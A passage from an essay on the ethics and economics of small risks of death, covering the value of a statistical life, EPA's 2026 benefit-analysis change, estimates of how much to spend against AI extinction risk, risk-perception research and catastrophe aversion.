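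British officials can use a similar measure, the value of a prevented fatality, but for health they often use quality-adjusted life years, which count a year of poor health as less than a year of good health. *How should government choose between different life saving policy options* (Regulatory Policy Committee, 2025) reports that the Treasury's guidance values one such year at £70,000, while NICE, which assesses treatments for the health service, generally used £20,000 to £30,000. By Kearsley's figures, an average 40-year-old American has 33.6 such years left. At the Treasury's rate, and without discounting later years, that person's death would count for about £2.4 million, far less than the American VSL.

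### A rule with only its costs in dollars

In January 2026 EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two common air pollutants. It announced the change in its economic analysis of a rule on new gas turbines. EPA (2026) says its earlier estimates gave the public "a false sense of precision". It is unsure, among other things, how the death rate changes with the level of pollution, whether there is a safe level, and how to value the deaths. It will report emissions in tons until it is confident enough in its models to put dollar values on the benefits again.

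The analysis still gives costs in dollars. It estimates that the rule will save turbine operators between $33.8 million and $87.0 million in total by 2032, at a 3% discount rate. It describes the illnesses that the pollutants cause but doesn't estimate how many people will fall ill or die.

Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, reply that EPA's earlier analyses included ranges and sensitivity tests, and that expert panels had reviewed the methods for decades. They add that costs are uncertain too, though the turbine analysis covers this in only six lines. Leaving out the value of lower mortality from these two pollutants is a large omission, because it has supplied most of the measured benefits of all federal regulation in recent decades. EPA had estimated that a stricter limit on fine particles, set in 2024, would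 bring up to 4,500 fewer premature deaths and $46 billion in net benefits in 2032.

An EPA spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that "Not monetizing DOES NOT equal not considering," but the legal scholar Richard Revesz told NPR, in a report republished by GBH, that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains that Congress told EPA to base most air-pollution standards on health or available technology, without weighing costs against the dollar value of health. The dollar comparisons come from presidential orders that courts don't enforce. A newspaper headline claiming that EPA now valued human life at zero dollars was therefore misleading about the law.

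I think EPA has a point about precision, but it is wrong to leave the figure out. Its doubts are mostly about how many people the pollution kills, and a range of estimates would express those doubts better than a blank. When only one side of a comparison has a total, readers will tend to treat the other as zero. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*, which Hubbell co-wrote, puts the air-pollution harm from repealing standards for cars and power plants at about $780 billion. Readers given only the tons of pollution couldn't tell whether the harm was that large or a thousand times smaller.

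EPA is also considering whether to treat pollution below its national air-quality standards separately from pollution above them. If it ignored the pollution below the standards, it would be using a cutoff. Hubbell and Krupnick object that the standards reflect a policy decision, not a level below which pollution stops causing deaths. They say the evidence supports the view that risk rises in a straight line with pollution, with no safe threshold.

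### The death behind the price

The philosopher John Broome raised a deeper objection in *Trying to Value a Life* (1978). Suppose a project worth $20 million will kill exactly one of a million people, and nobody knows which one. Each of them would accept $10 to bear the risk, so the death seems to cost $10 million and the project should go ahead. Then somebody discovers the victim's name. That person won't accept any sum of money to die, so the cost is now infinite and the project should stop. But the officials in charge always knew that there would be such a person. They got the $10 million price only because they didn't know the name, and they used it to avoid asking what the death itself costs.

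This resembles Reibetanz Moreau's argument about the labourers in the mined field, and it leads to the same gridlock if a price that no one can pay can block a project. But Broome was criticizing the use of money to measure the value of a life. A person who refuses every offer shows only that money is useless to the dead, which doesn't imply that the death is infinitely bad or that it outweighs ten other deaths.

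Steuwer's distinction between chance and ignorance would also limit the argument to victims whose fate is already settled. Many pollution deaths are settled in this way because they depend on existing facts about people's bodies.

I think the argument succeeds against the claim that $10 compensates the person who dies, but it is weaker against the everyday use of the VSL. Suppose a city can spend $10 million on one road junction and save one life on average, or spend it on another and save two. It should choose the second whatever price it puts on a life, because the same price applies at both junctions. The price makes a difference only when the city compares safety with something else, such as a library. If the city refuses to name a price, it still has to choose between them, and its choice will imply one.

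### Rich towns and poor towns

Richer people will usually pay more for the same reduction in risk. Kearsley assumes that the VSL rises in proportion to income, so if average earnings double, the VSL doubles. If we apply the same rule to individuals, a lawyer who earns ten times as much as a cleaner has ten times the VSL.

Suppose a factory can be built next to either of two towns of 100,000 people, and will give each resident of that town a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. Residents of the rich town would pay $200 each to keep it away, and residents of the poor town would pay $50. We should expect one death in either case. But measured by what people would pay, the loss is $20 million in the rich town and $5 million in the poor one, so by that measure the factory should go next to the poor town. Yet residents of the poor town have no weaker a complaint than residents of the rich one, since *p*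 and *H* are the same in both places.

American agencies avoid this result within the country by using an average. EPA's guidance applies the same figure regardless of age or income. With *V* at $10 million, the factory does $10 million of harm in either town. This brings the calculation closer to counting expected deaths, but it can also make poor people pay for safety they don't want. If removing the risk costs $75 per resident and the residents have to pay, removing it is worthwhile at the average figure, although people in the poor town would rather spend the money on food or heating. It seems reasonable to use people's own valuations when they are buying safety for themselves, and a common figure when somebody else is endangering them.

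### Paying and being paid

We could ask somebody who lives under a flight path how much they would pay to remove the risk, or how much they would want for accepting it. Standard theory predicts nearly the same answer to both questions when the risk is tiny, because a gain or loss of $100 hardly changes anyone's wealth. But in surveys, people often demand several times as much to accept a risk as they would pay to remove it. If our 100,000 people would each pay $100 but would want $500, the VSL could be $10 million or $50 million.

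The right question depends on what people are entitled to. If the residents have a right to be free of the risk, the airline has to buy their consent, and the $500 is the relevant figure. Asking what they would pay to be left alone assumes that the airline may endanger them unless they pay. The EPA's definition uses what people would pay, even for pollution that others impose on them.

Economists can reply that the larger figure is unreliable. Some people name a huge sum to reject the question, and others may be bargaining. Workers do accept money for doing dangerous jobs, and wage studies don't generally produce enormous values. But the people under the flight path, unlike workers who agreed to take a dangerous job, never agreed to the risk.

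### When the risk is large

If the amount people would pay to avoid a risk rose in proportion to the risk, it would soon exceed what anyone has. The textbook chapter *Valuing Life* divides what people would pay by the size of the risk, as EPA does, but points out that certain death also differs in kind from a small risk. For example, society disapproves of suicide but accepts that people drive compact cars, which are less safe than large ones.

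We can work out roughly where the line bends. Suppose someone has a VSL of $10 million and will spend $56,000 a year for the next 40 years, or $2.24 million in all. Suppose also that each extra dollar becomes four times as valuable to them when their spending halves, and that they can spread any payment evenly over the 40 years. To remove a chance of death *p*, they would give up a share of their lifetime spending equal to *vp*/(1 + *vp*), where *v* is their VSL divided by their lifetime spending, or about 4.46.

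| Chance of death removed | VSL × chance | What the person would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | about $9,960 |
| 1 in 100 | $100,000 | about $96,000 |
| 1 in 10 | $1 million | about $690,000 |
| 1 in 2 | $5 million | about $1.5 million |
| Certain | $10 million | about $1.8 million |

The payments rise more slowly than the risk because the person is running out of money, not because they care less about each additional chance of dying. Under proportional discounting, someone with a 50% chance of death still has a complaint of half of *H*. The sum they would accept to take on the risk would rise faster than the risk, and for certain death no sum might be enough.

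### Jones on the price of AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (2025), the economist Charles Jones applies this kind of price to the possibility that AI causes human extinction. He starts from a value of $10 million per life, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). The table above suggests that a typical American might pay nearly that much if they could spread the payment over a lifetime. For a risk that arrives within 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate, before adjusting for how much the spending would reduce the risk.

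Jones supports the idea by comparing AI to Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activities in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. I find this comparison less helpful than it looks, because at the same rate a 1% risk would justify giving up about 13% of one year's GDP, or roughly a ninth of Jones's $100,000. The 0.3% also describes deaths that happened despite the cutbacks, so we can't tell from it how much the cutbacks reduced the risk. Jones acknowledges that the comparison has many limits and that the response to Covid may not have been the right size.

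The main argument is a model in which one representative person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. Extinction either happens at the end of a fixed period or doesn't happen at all. In the baseline case the period is ten years and the risk is 1%. Half of that risk is beyond anyone's control, and spending the equivalent of a full year's GDP would halve the rest. If *g* is total spending, measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is:

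0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^*g*.

The person should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption. Jones finds that this happens at 15.8% of GDP a year. Over ten years *g* is 1.58, which lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Assumption | Best spending per year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
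| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation as large as the present one | 29.5% |

Jones then runs the model 10 million times with assumptions drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The average result is 8.1% of GDP a year. About 65% of the runs justify spending at least 1%, and 33% justify spending nothing. If the risk can be as high as 10%, the average rises to 20.7%.

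Spending nothing is best when the risk is low or money does little to reduce it. Either cutting the baseline risk to 0.1% or making the spending five times less effective is enough to make zero the best amount. The risk still counts in proportion to its size, unlike on the cutoff view, but even the first dollar reduces it too little to be worth spending.

The high value of a life explains why the recommended sums are so large, but the effectiveness of spending is the weakest part of the estimate. Nobody has measured how much of the risk a year's GDP would remove. Jones assumes it is between 0% and 99% of the removable part, with every value equally likely, so I would put little weight on the 8.1%. The more robust result is that if the risk is near 1% and money can remove a fair part of it, the right amount to spend is several percent of GDP, even for people who care only about themselves.

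Since everyone in the model is alike, each person gets safety that is worth more to them than what they pay, so justifying the spending doesn't require adding up different people's benefits. But real taxpayers differ. An 85-year-old has fewer years to protect, and someone with no savings may have more urgent uses for the money.

### Shulman and Thornley's list

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, also argue from the interests of people alive today, but they price a list of actual projects. They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would each kill at least 5 billion people. Combining published estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance of such a catastrophe at about 17% over a century, or 1.85% per decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the average American has about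 a 1% chance of dying in one in the next decade, roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

They estimate that a set of precautions, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and research on AI safety, would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Their cautious calculation counts only American lives:

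1. Each American's risk of death falls by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Among 330 million people, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
3. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and we discount it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

The benefit exceeds the cost, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive. If the reduction is 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost, assuming a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%.

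The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is Shulman and Thornley's own judgment. They ask us to imagine many worlds that fit our evidence about this one, and they think the precautions would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. On their cautious figures, the spending breaks even at about one in 1,600, so if the true figure were one in 5,000, the package would cost more than its benefits are worth.

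Their use of the VSL is easier to justify than Jones's $100,000 figure, because the change in each person's risk is within the range that regulators usually handle. The precautions would cost about $1,200 per American and provide each with safety worth almost $2,000, an amount most people could pay over a decade.

The two papers nevertheless recommend very different amounts for AI. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over ten years for AI safety and governance, while at Jones's baseline rate the United States would spend about $12 billion a day. Shulman and Thornley priced projects already proposed, whereas Jones assumed that the money could be spent usefully however large the budget became.

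## Why do people fear some tiny risks and ignore others, and does that bear on ethics?

When a government values safety by what people would pay for it, any mistakes they make about small chances carry over into that value. Psychologists and engineers have studied reactions to small risks since the 1960s. They agree that people don't judge these risks by the number of deaths alone, but disagree about how much of this is a mistake.

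### Risks people choose

Chauncey Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) used accident statistics rather than surveys to study which risks people accept. Starr, an engineer, assumed that societies find an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and its death toll by trial and error, so past deaths should reveal that balance. His best-known conclusion was that the public accepts voluntary risks about 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. He also thought that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

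Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, repeated Starr's analysis on the same data and got different results. Risk rose with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The two curves cross, so there is no fixed ratio between them. Starr's involuntary curve had only four points (cars, airlines, electricity and natural hazards), and he had assigned natural hazards no benefit. He valued the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person, while another reasonable method gives about $100.

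Otway and Cohen still believed that choice and control affect which risks people accept, but the figure of 1,000 is too unreliable to use. Accident statistics also show only which risks people put up with. The farmers under the flight path, for example, live with the danger of falling debris, but nobody asked whether they accept it.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 people from the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic group, to judge 30 activities and technologies, from skiing to nuclear power. Participants also scored each one on nine scales, such as how voluntary the risk is, how new it is and how much people dread it. Scores on the different scales were so closely correlated that two factors explained 80% of the variation. One, now known as dread, goes with hazards that are deadly and can kill many people at once. The other, unfamiliarity,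 goes with hazards that are new, slow to take effect and poorly understood.

*Perception of Risk* (Slovic 1987) described a larger study with 81 hazards and 18 scales. Dread best predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' ratings followed yearly deaths much more closely. Members of the League ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30 items, while experts ranked it 20th.

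Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online. The order in which people ranked the risks had barely changed in 35 years (the rank correlation was 0.83), and two similar factors explained 84% of the variation. But people did not rate unfamiliar hazards as riskier. At a given level of dread, they gave higher ratings to the hazards they considered better understood. Dread and the demand for safety also came apart:

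| Hazard | Perceived risk (least risky item = 10) | Dread, from 1 to 7 | How many times safer it should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Smoking | 56 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 4.5 | 0.7 |
| Vaccinations | 20 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

These people dreaded flying much more than driving, yet they rated driving as riskier. They wanted cars to be almost eight times safer but would have let airlines become somewhat more dangerous (a figure below 1 in the last column means that people would accept more risk from that hazard). The last column comes from only 33 people, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, someone can dread a hazard without overestimating its risk or wanting the government to do more about it.

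The two factors, dread and unfamiliarity, are also less distinct when more hazards are included. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 hazards. The main dimension was mostly dread and correlated at 0.82 with perceived risk, but some measures of unfamiliarity were as closely tied to it as to the second dimension. *Public health crisis as a stress test* found that the nine scales did not always divide into dread and unfamiliarity for Covid-19, mpox and their vaccines.

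### Too much weight, or none

These ratings don't tell us what people do with a probability once they know it. The best-known account of that is prospect theory, by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their 1992 version, people multiply the value of an outcome by a weight *w*(*p*) instead of by its probability *p*:

*w*(*p*) = *p*^δ / (*p*^δ + (1 − *p*)^δ)^(1/δ)

They estimated δ at 0.69 for losses. For a 1 in 1,000 chance of a loss, the calculation goes:

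1. 0.001^0.69 = 0.00851, and 0.999^0.69 = 0.99931.
2. These add up to 1.00782, which becomes 1.01135 when raised to the power 1/0.69.
3. *w*(0.001) = 0.00851/1.01135, or about 0.0084.

A chance of 1 in 1,000 therefore has about the influence that a chance of 8 in 1,000 should have.

| Chance of loss | Weight | Weight divided by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.454 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.170 | 1.7 |
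| 1 in 100 | 0.040 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0084 | 8.4 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.000072 | 72 |

This may describe people well, but it would be a bad rule for measuring complaints, because dividing the same danger among 1,000 firms, as in the earlier factory example, would make a person's total complaint nearly nine times as strong.

The last two rows also go beyond the evidence, because Tversky and Kahneman fitted the formula to the choices of 25 students who saw no probability below 1%. In 1979 they had warned that people either overweight very unlikely events or ignore them.

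People also often ignore small risks. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, used insurance experiments to study whether people protect themselves against rare but severe losses. In a well-known 1977 experiment, participants were more willing to insure against likely small losses than unlikely large ones, even when the average loss was the same. If they had overweighted small chances, they would have preferred to insure against the unlikely losses. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, found both errors in one experiment. When the chance of a loss was 1%, some people bid nothing for insurance and others bid far more than the average loss, so the average bid would describe hardly any of them.

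The way a risk is described can affect whether people round it down. In a 1978 study of seat belts, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told some people that about one car trip in 3.5 million ends in a fatal accident. They told others that the chance of dying over 50 years of driving is about 1%. These are nearly the same danger, since 50 years is roughly 40,000 trips. In the first group, 10% expected to wear seat belts more often, compared with 39% in the second. The way small risks add up, which is a theoretical problem for the cutoff view, also affects people's decisions about wearing seat belts.

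### Electric shocks and arsenic

Rottenstreich and Hsee argued in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001) that probability matters less when an outcome stirs strong feelings. They asked students to imagine an experiment that might give them a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median student would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the median student would pay $1 and $18. In another experiment, 70% of students preferred $50 to a kiss from their favourite film star when both were certain, but 65% preferred the kiss when they had a 1% chance of getting either.

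One explanation is that people react to a mental picture of the outcome, which is about as vivid when the chance is 1% as when it is 99%. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, offer a simpler explanation, that $20 is easy to multiply by 1% and an electric shock is not. Death is also hard to multiply by a probability, so on both explanations we should expect people to be fairly insensitive to how likely it is.

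The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this insensitivity probability neglect, meaning that people react to how bad an outcome would be with little regard to how likely it is. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he reported asking law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some read a neutral description, and others read that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful. The median answers were:

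| Risk of cancer | Neutral description | Gruesome description |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | $25 | $100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 | $100 |

With the gruesome description, the median answer was the same even when the risk was ten times larger. Officials who took these answers at face value would get a value of a statistical life anywhere from $10 million to $100 million. However, the scenarios in both studies were imaginary, and different students answered each version, so none of them could see that their answer was inconsistent with the others.

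### The case of AI

Judging by Slovic's scales, people should be terrified of human extinction caused by AI, because it would be involuntary, uncontrollable, new and fatal to everyone. Hussain and colleagues include AI among their 1,004 hazards, but the term covers homework tools as well as machines that might kill us, so we can't learn much from a single rating about how people see the risk of extinction. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025) finds that familiarity, trust and privacy influence how people see the risks of more limited systems.

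People have feared extinction less than the scales would suggest. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults, and about 72% said that in daily life they worried little or not at all about AI. Only 4% thought AI was the most likely cause of human extinction, compared with 42% for nuclear war. Yet 22% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause extinction within 50 years. Worry was more closely related to expecting AI to do net harm than to expecting it to cause extinction.

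Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which messages would make people act, for example by signing a petition. In each of 15 questions, 1,063 Americans saw four of 18 messages and picked the most and least compelling. The messages covered six themes, and those about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-to-last in most groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

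Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth and struggle to relate to dangers outside their experience. The message test didn't check any of these explanations. It also measured only how messages compared with one another, so a message could come last and still move many people. With three messages per theme, one badly written message can lower the theme's average, as happened with mental health.

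Concern about AI's present harms and concern about extinction don't seem to compete. According to DIZH, a digital research initiative of Zurich's universities, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran experiments with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, who were more concerned about immediate harms such as job loss and discrimination than about extinction. Reading apocalyptic warnings didn't reduce their concern about immediate harms, so Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussing long-term risks need not distract from present ones. Clearer Thinking surveyed people about 16 worries and found one dominant factor, which means that people who worry about one effect of AI tend to worry about the others.

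Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Of about 180 people there, 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 people gave the same answer twice and the survey offered only seven wide ranges. Soares was also the speaker and a co-author of the book, and people who attend such a talk are not typical of the public. The survey shows that an hour of argument can change some minds, especially newcomers' minds, but it isn't evidence of how people treat small chances, since few in this audience thought the chance was small.

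None of these surveys gave people a probability of extinction and asked how much it should count. Someone who ranks the message last may be rounding a small chance down to zero, but they may instead think the chance is zero or that a petition wouldn't help.

### Mistakes and values

Sunstein regards much of this behaviour as error and thinks governments should inform people about the real probabilities instead of writing their fears into law. Slovic sees "wisdom as well as error" in public attitudes, because death counts leave out whether people consented, whether they have any control, who benefits and whether a disaster is possible. *Science, Values, & Risk* adds that people who distrust those in charge of a risk are more likely to find it unacceptably high.

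Each of them is right about some of the evidence. One way to separate errors from values is to ask whether people are responding to the risk itself or only to how it is described. Driving is equally dangerous whether we count by the trip or by the lifetime, so the two groups' reactions to seat belts can't both be sensible. But if nobody asked the farmers under the flight path for their consent, that remains true however we describe the risk.

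The arsenic study looks like a harder case because the gruesome description gave students relevant information. A painful death is worse than a painless one, so *H*, the complaint against certain death, should be larger. But a larger *H* should raise the price by the same proportion at both levels of risk. Instead, the median price quadrupled at 1 in a million and stayed the same at 1 in 100,000.

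Slovic's side has a problem too, because people's risk ratings may partly reflect whether they like a technology. According to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), studies in many fields find that people see useful technologies as safer. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such link, but they had one group judge the risks and another judge the benefits. If people rate nuclear power as more dangerous because they dislike it, their ratings aren't independent evidence of what is wrong with it.

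Some philosophers' intuitions may have the same origins. The feeling that a one-in-a-million risk is nothing supports the cutoff view, but drivers feel the same about a single trip, and some stop feeling that way when they see the lifetime figure, which is a reason to trust the feeling less. On the other side, probability neglect could explain some of the horror at Smith's game of Russian roulette, in which the chance of death is smaller than the risk from a toaster. It can't explain the judgment that we should save the doomed Californian in Dust, because someone is certain to die in that case, so there is no small probability for us to exaggerate.

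### What could strengthen a complaint?

Of the factors that affect how much people fear a risk, consent has the best claim to matter morally. Someone who chooses to climb a mountain for fun can hardly object to others about the ordinary dangers of climbing, while a person who had no choice can. Control matters for a similar reason, since people who could easily have avoided a harm have less cause to complain, as in Voorhoeve's case of the woman who ignored a warning. But people overestimate their control. Svenson found in 1981 that 93% of a group of American students considered themselves more skilful drivers than the median of their group.

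Fairness matters when one person bears the risk and another enjoys the benefit. Subtracting each person's benefit from their complaint about the risk already accounts for part of this, because someone who gains nothing keeps their full complaint. The residents of a town may have a further complaint if officials choose it for every dangerous factory.

Unfamiliarity is a weaker ground for complaint. It gives us a reason to investigate a risk, and perhaps to allow for a higher probability than the official estimate, but a familiar danger with the same *p* and *H* is just as likely to kill. The potential for disaster may matter in other ways, but it doesn't obviously strengthen any one person's complaint, since my death is no worse for me if others die too.

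The British limits on risk are ten times stricter for the public than for workers. If lack of consent strengthened a complaint by the same factor, a one-in-a-million chance of death would count for *H*/100,000. Even Starr's factor of 1,000 would raise it only to *H*/1,000. Slovic's values can therefore change the result of a close comparison, but they can't bring proportional discounting close to the full-weight view. The exception would be a complaint that doesn't depend on probability at all, such as the sleeping man's objection that someone is using his life for a game.

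### Is fear a harm?

Fear is unpleasant and can ruin sleep and health, so it counts even if the feared event never happens. It can also do more harm than the risk itself. For someone with 40 years left to live, a one-in-a-million chance of death shortens life by 21 minutes on average. If an hour of worry is a tenth as bad as losing an hour of life, that person loses more by worrying for four hours. We don't need to discount a complaint about this worry for improbability, as we would a complaint about dying, because the worry is already happening.

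Fear also does indirect harm. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) starts from the puzzle that risks experts consider minor often cause strong public concern and have large effects on society and the economy. Some of these effects are deadly. Gigerenzer estimated in 2006 that about 1,500 more Americans died on the roads in the year after the September 2001 attacks because people drove instead of flying.

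Sunstein accepts that fear is a real harm even when it is unfounded, but it doesn't follow that officials should always remove whatever people fear. A leaflet that calms people may be much cheaper than a new filter at the waterworks. If every fear gave people a full complaint, campaigners could create complaints by frightening people, and residents could keep out a harmless neighbour because of prejudice.

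Scanlon's idea of security concerns only *justified* confidence. A family whose water company has lied about arsenic lacks that confidence and can object, whatever the true level is. Someone who stays afraid after honest and careful testing deserves sympathy and perhaps help, but has a weaker objection to the company.

People also do not consent to a risk just by not fearing it. If most people rarely think about extinction from AI, their complaints against anyone who exposes them to that risk are just as strong, though they are less likely to voice them.

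## Is it worse if people would all die together than one by one?

Under proportional discounting, a one-in-a-million chance of death gives a person the same complaint whether everybody tosses their own coins or one set of tosses decides for all of humanity. The expected number of deaths is also the same, so people have no reason to prefer either version, whether they add complaints up or compare them one by one. Most people feel there must be a difference, but they disagree about which version is worse.

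*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) discusses an example from Sunstein in which three environmental problems each have 200 expected deaths. The first has a one-in-a-million chance of killing 200 million people, the second has a 50% chance of killing 400, and the third will certainly kill 200. Sunstein would give priority to the first, because he thinks losing two-thirds of the American population is much more than a million times as bad as losing 200 people. Rheinberger and Treich call one risk more catastrophic than another when both have the same expected deaths but its possible death tolls are more spread out. Catastrophe aversion is a preference for the less spread-out risk.

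### One plane or two

The US President and Vice President don't fly together. If every flight had a 1% chance of a fatal crash, their prospects would be:

| | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same plane | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate planes | 98.01% | 1.98% | 0.01% |

Suppose a country's two leaders can fly together or separately, and each has a 1% chance of dying either way. Flying separately makes it a hundred times less likely that the country loses both, but nearly doubles the chance that it loses at least one. Flying separately is still sensible because the government can carry on as long as one of them is alive.

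Schelling gave the opposite advice to a family of four who must fly and know that one of four aircraft is defective, but not which one. If they each take a different aircraft, one of them will die and the other three will grieve. If they fly together, there is a three-in-four chance that they all live, and if they die, hardly anyone in the family is left to mourn.

The two cases differ in what would survive. A government, a language or an orchestra can outlast the deaths of some of its members but not of all of them. Eight thousand deaths scattered around the world would threaten few such things, while the shared version puts all of them at risk at once, along with everybody who could rebuild them. Separate deaths seem worse if we consider only grief. If each victim leaves ten people who loved them, the separate version leaves about 80,000 people bereaved and the shared version leaves none.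 But hardly anyone thinks extinction would be less bad because nobody would be left to mourn.

Whether people would die together could also affect the size of each person's complaint. Someone who hopes that others will finish their work, or at least remember them, loses more by dying with everyone else, so *H* is larger for them in that case. A mother's hope that her daughter will survive makes no such difference, because the daughter's chance of dying is the same either way. Even if dying with everyone were twice as bad for a person as dying alone, their discounted complaint would only rise from one millionth of *H* to two millionths.

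### Keeney's conflict

Spreading a risk fairly can make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose Ann and Bob face independent risks that add up to one expected death:

| Ann's risk | Bob's risk | Nobody dies | One dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 75% | 25% | 18.75% | 62.5% | 18.75% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

The more equal their risks, the greater the chance that both die. Let *L*₁ be how bad it is if one person dies and *L*₂ how bad it is if two do. Someone who judges only by the number of deaths will prefer the last row to the first if:

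½ *L*₁ + ¼ *L*₂ < *L*₁, which means *L*₂ < 2*L*₁.

So to prefer equal risks, this person must think two deaths are less than twice as bad as one, whereas someone averse to catastrophes must think they are more than twice as bad. Keeney (1980) showed in *Equity and Public Risk* that this conflict is general. Any scale of badness that is based on the number of deaths and favours equal risks must also favour a gamble over a certain loss with the same expected number of deaths.

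We can avoid the conflict by counting fairness separately, instead of using one scale of deaths to measure both fairness and how bad the deaths are. The result also assumes that Ann's and Bob's risks are independent, which they don't have to be. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, point out that this assumption limits the result's relevance to real catastrophes. If a coin toss decides which of the two dies, each has a 50% chance of death and exactly one of them always dies. Otsuka's roulette wheel similarly spreads the risk of exactly one death equally among 40 million people.

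The coin toss is fair beforehand, but afterwards one person is dead and the other isn't. Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, distinguish these two kinds of fairness. If we want equal outcomes as well as equal chances, Ann and Bob have to live or die together, which is the most catastrophic arrangement. This arrangement is better than the coin toss by a measure that the economist Marc Fleurbaey proposed and Rheinberger and Treich describe. The measure values each outcome at the level of well-being that would be just as good if everybody had it. Let life be worth 1 and death 0, and suppose we average square roots to give more weight to the worse-off. When one of the two dies, the average square root is ½, so the outcome is worth ½², or ¼. When they share their fate, the outcome is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability, or ½ on average, which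 is twice as good.

Another reason to think the separate version is worse is that somebody is almost certain to die in it. This matters most to people who give a complaint less weight the less likely it is that anybody dies.

Both preferences, however, can lead someone to choose a higher chance of death for everyone. Suppose the shared risk is 0.9 in a million and the separate risk is 1 in a million. Someone sufficiently averse to catastrophe will choose the separate risk, although it kills 800 more people on average. If the two risks were swapped, someone who strongly prefers shared fates would make the same mistake by choosing the shared risk. Choosing the higher risk may not be a mistake if the reason is that people themselves want their communities to survive. Otherwise it is hard to see how we could justify the choice to any of them.

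### Limits on accidents with many deaths

A limit on each person's risk doesn't stop a single accident from killing many people, so some regulators also limit how often large accidents may happen. They use a frequency-number (FN) curve, which shows the yearly frequency of accidents that kill *N* or more people, for each *N*. Suppose a plant has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills ten people, and a 1 in 1 million chance of one that kills 200. Its curve is at about 1 in 10,000 up to *N* = 10, then 1 in 1 million up to *N* = 200, and zero after that.

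The regulator draws a limit line that the curve shouldn't rise above. TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives the usual form as *C*/*N*^α, where *C* is a constant that sets the height of the line. If α is 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times as rare, which is called a risk-neutral limit. If α is 2, the accident must be a hundred times as rare, which builds in an aversion to catastrophe.

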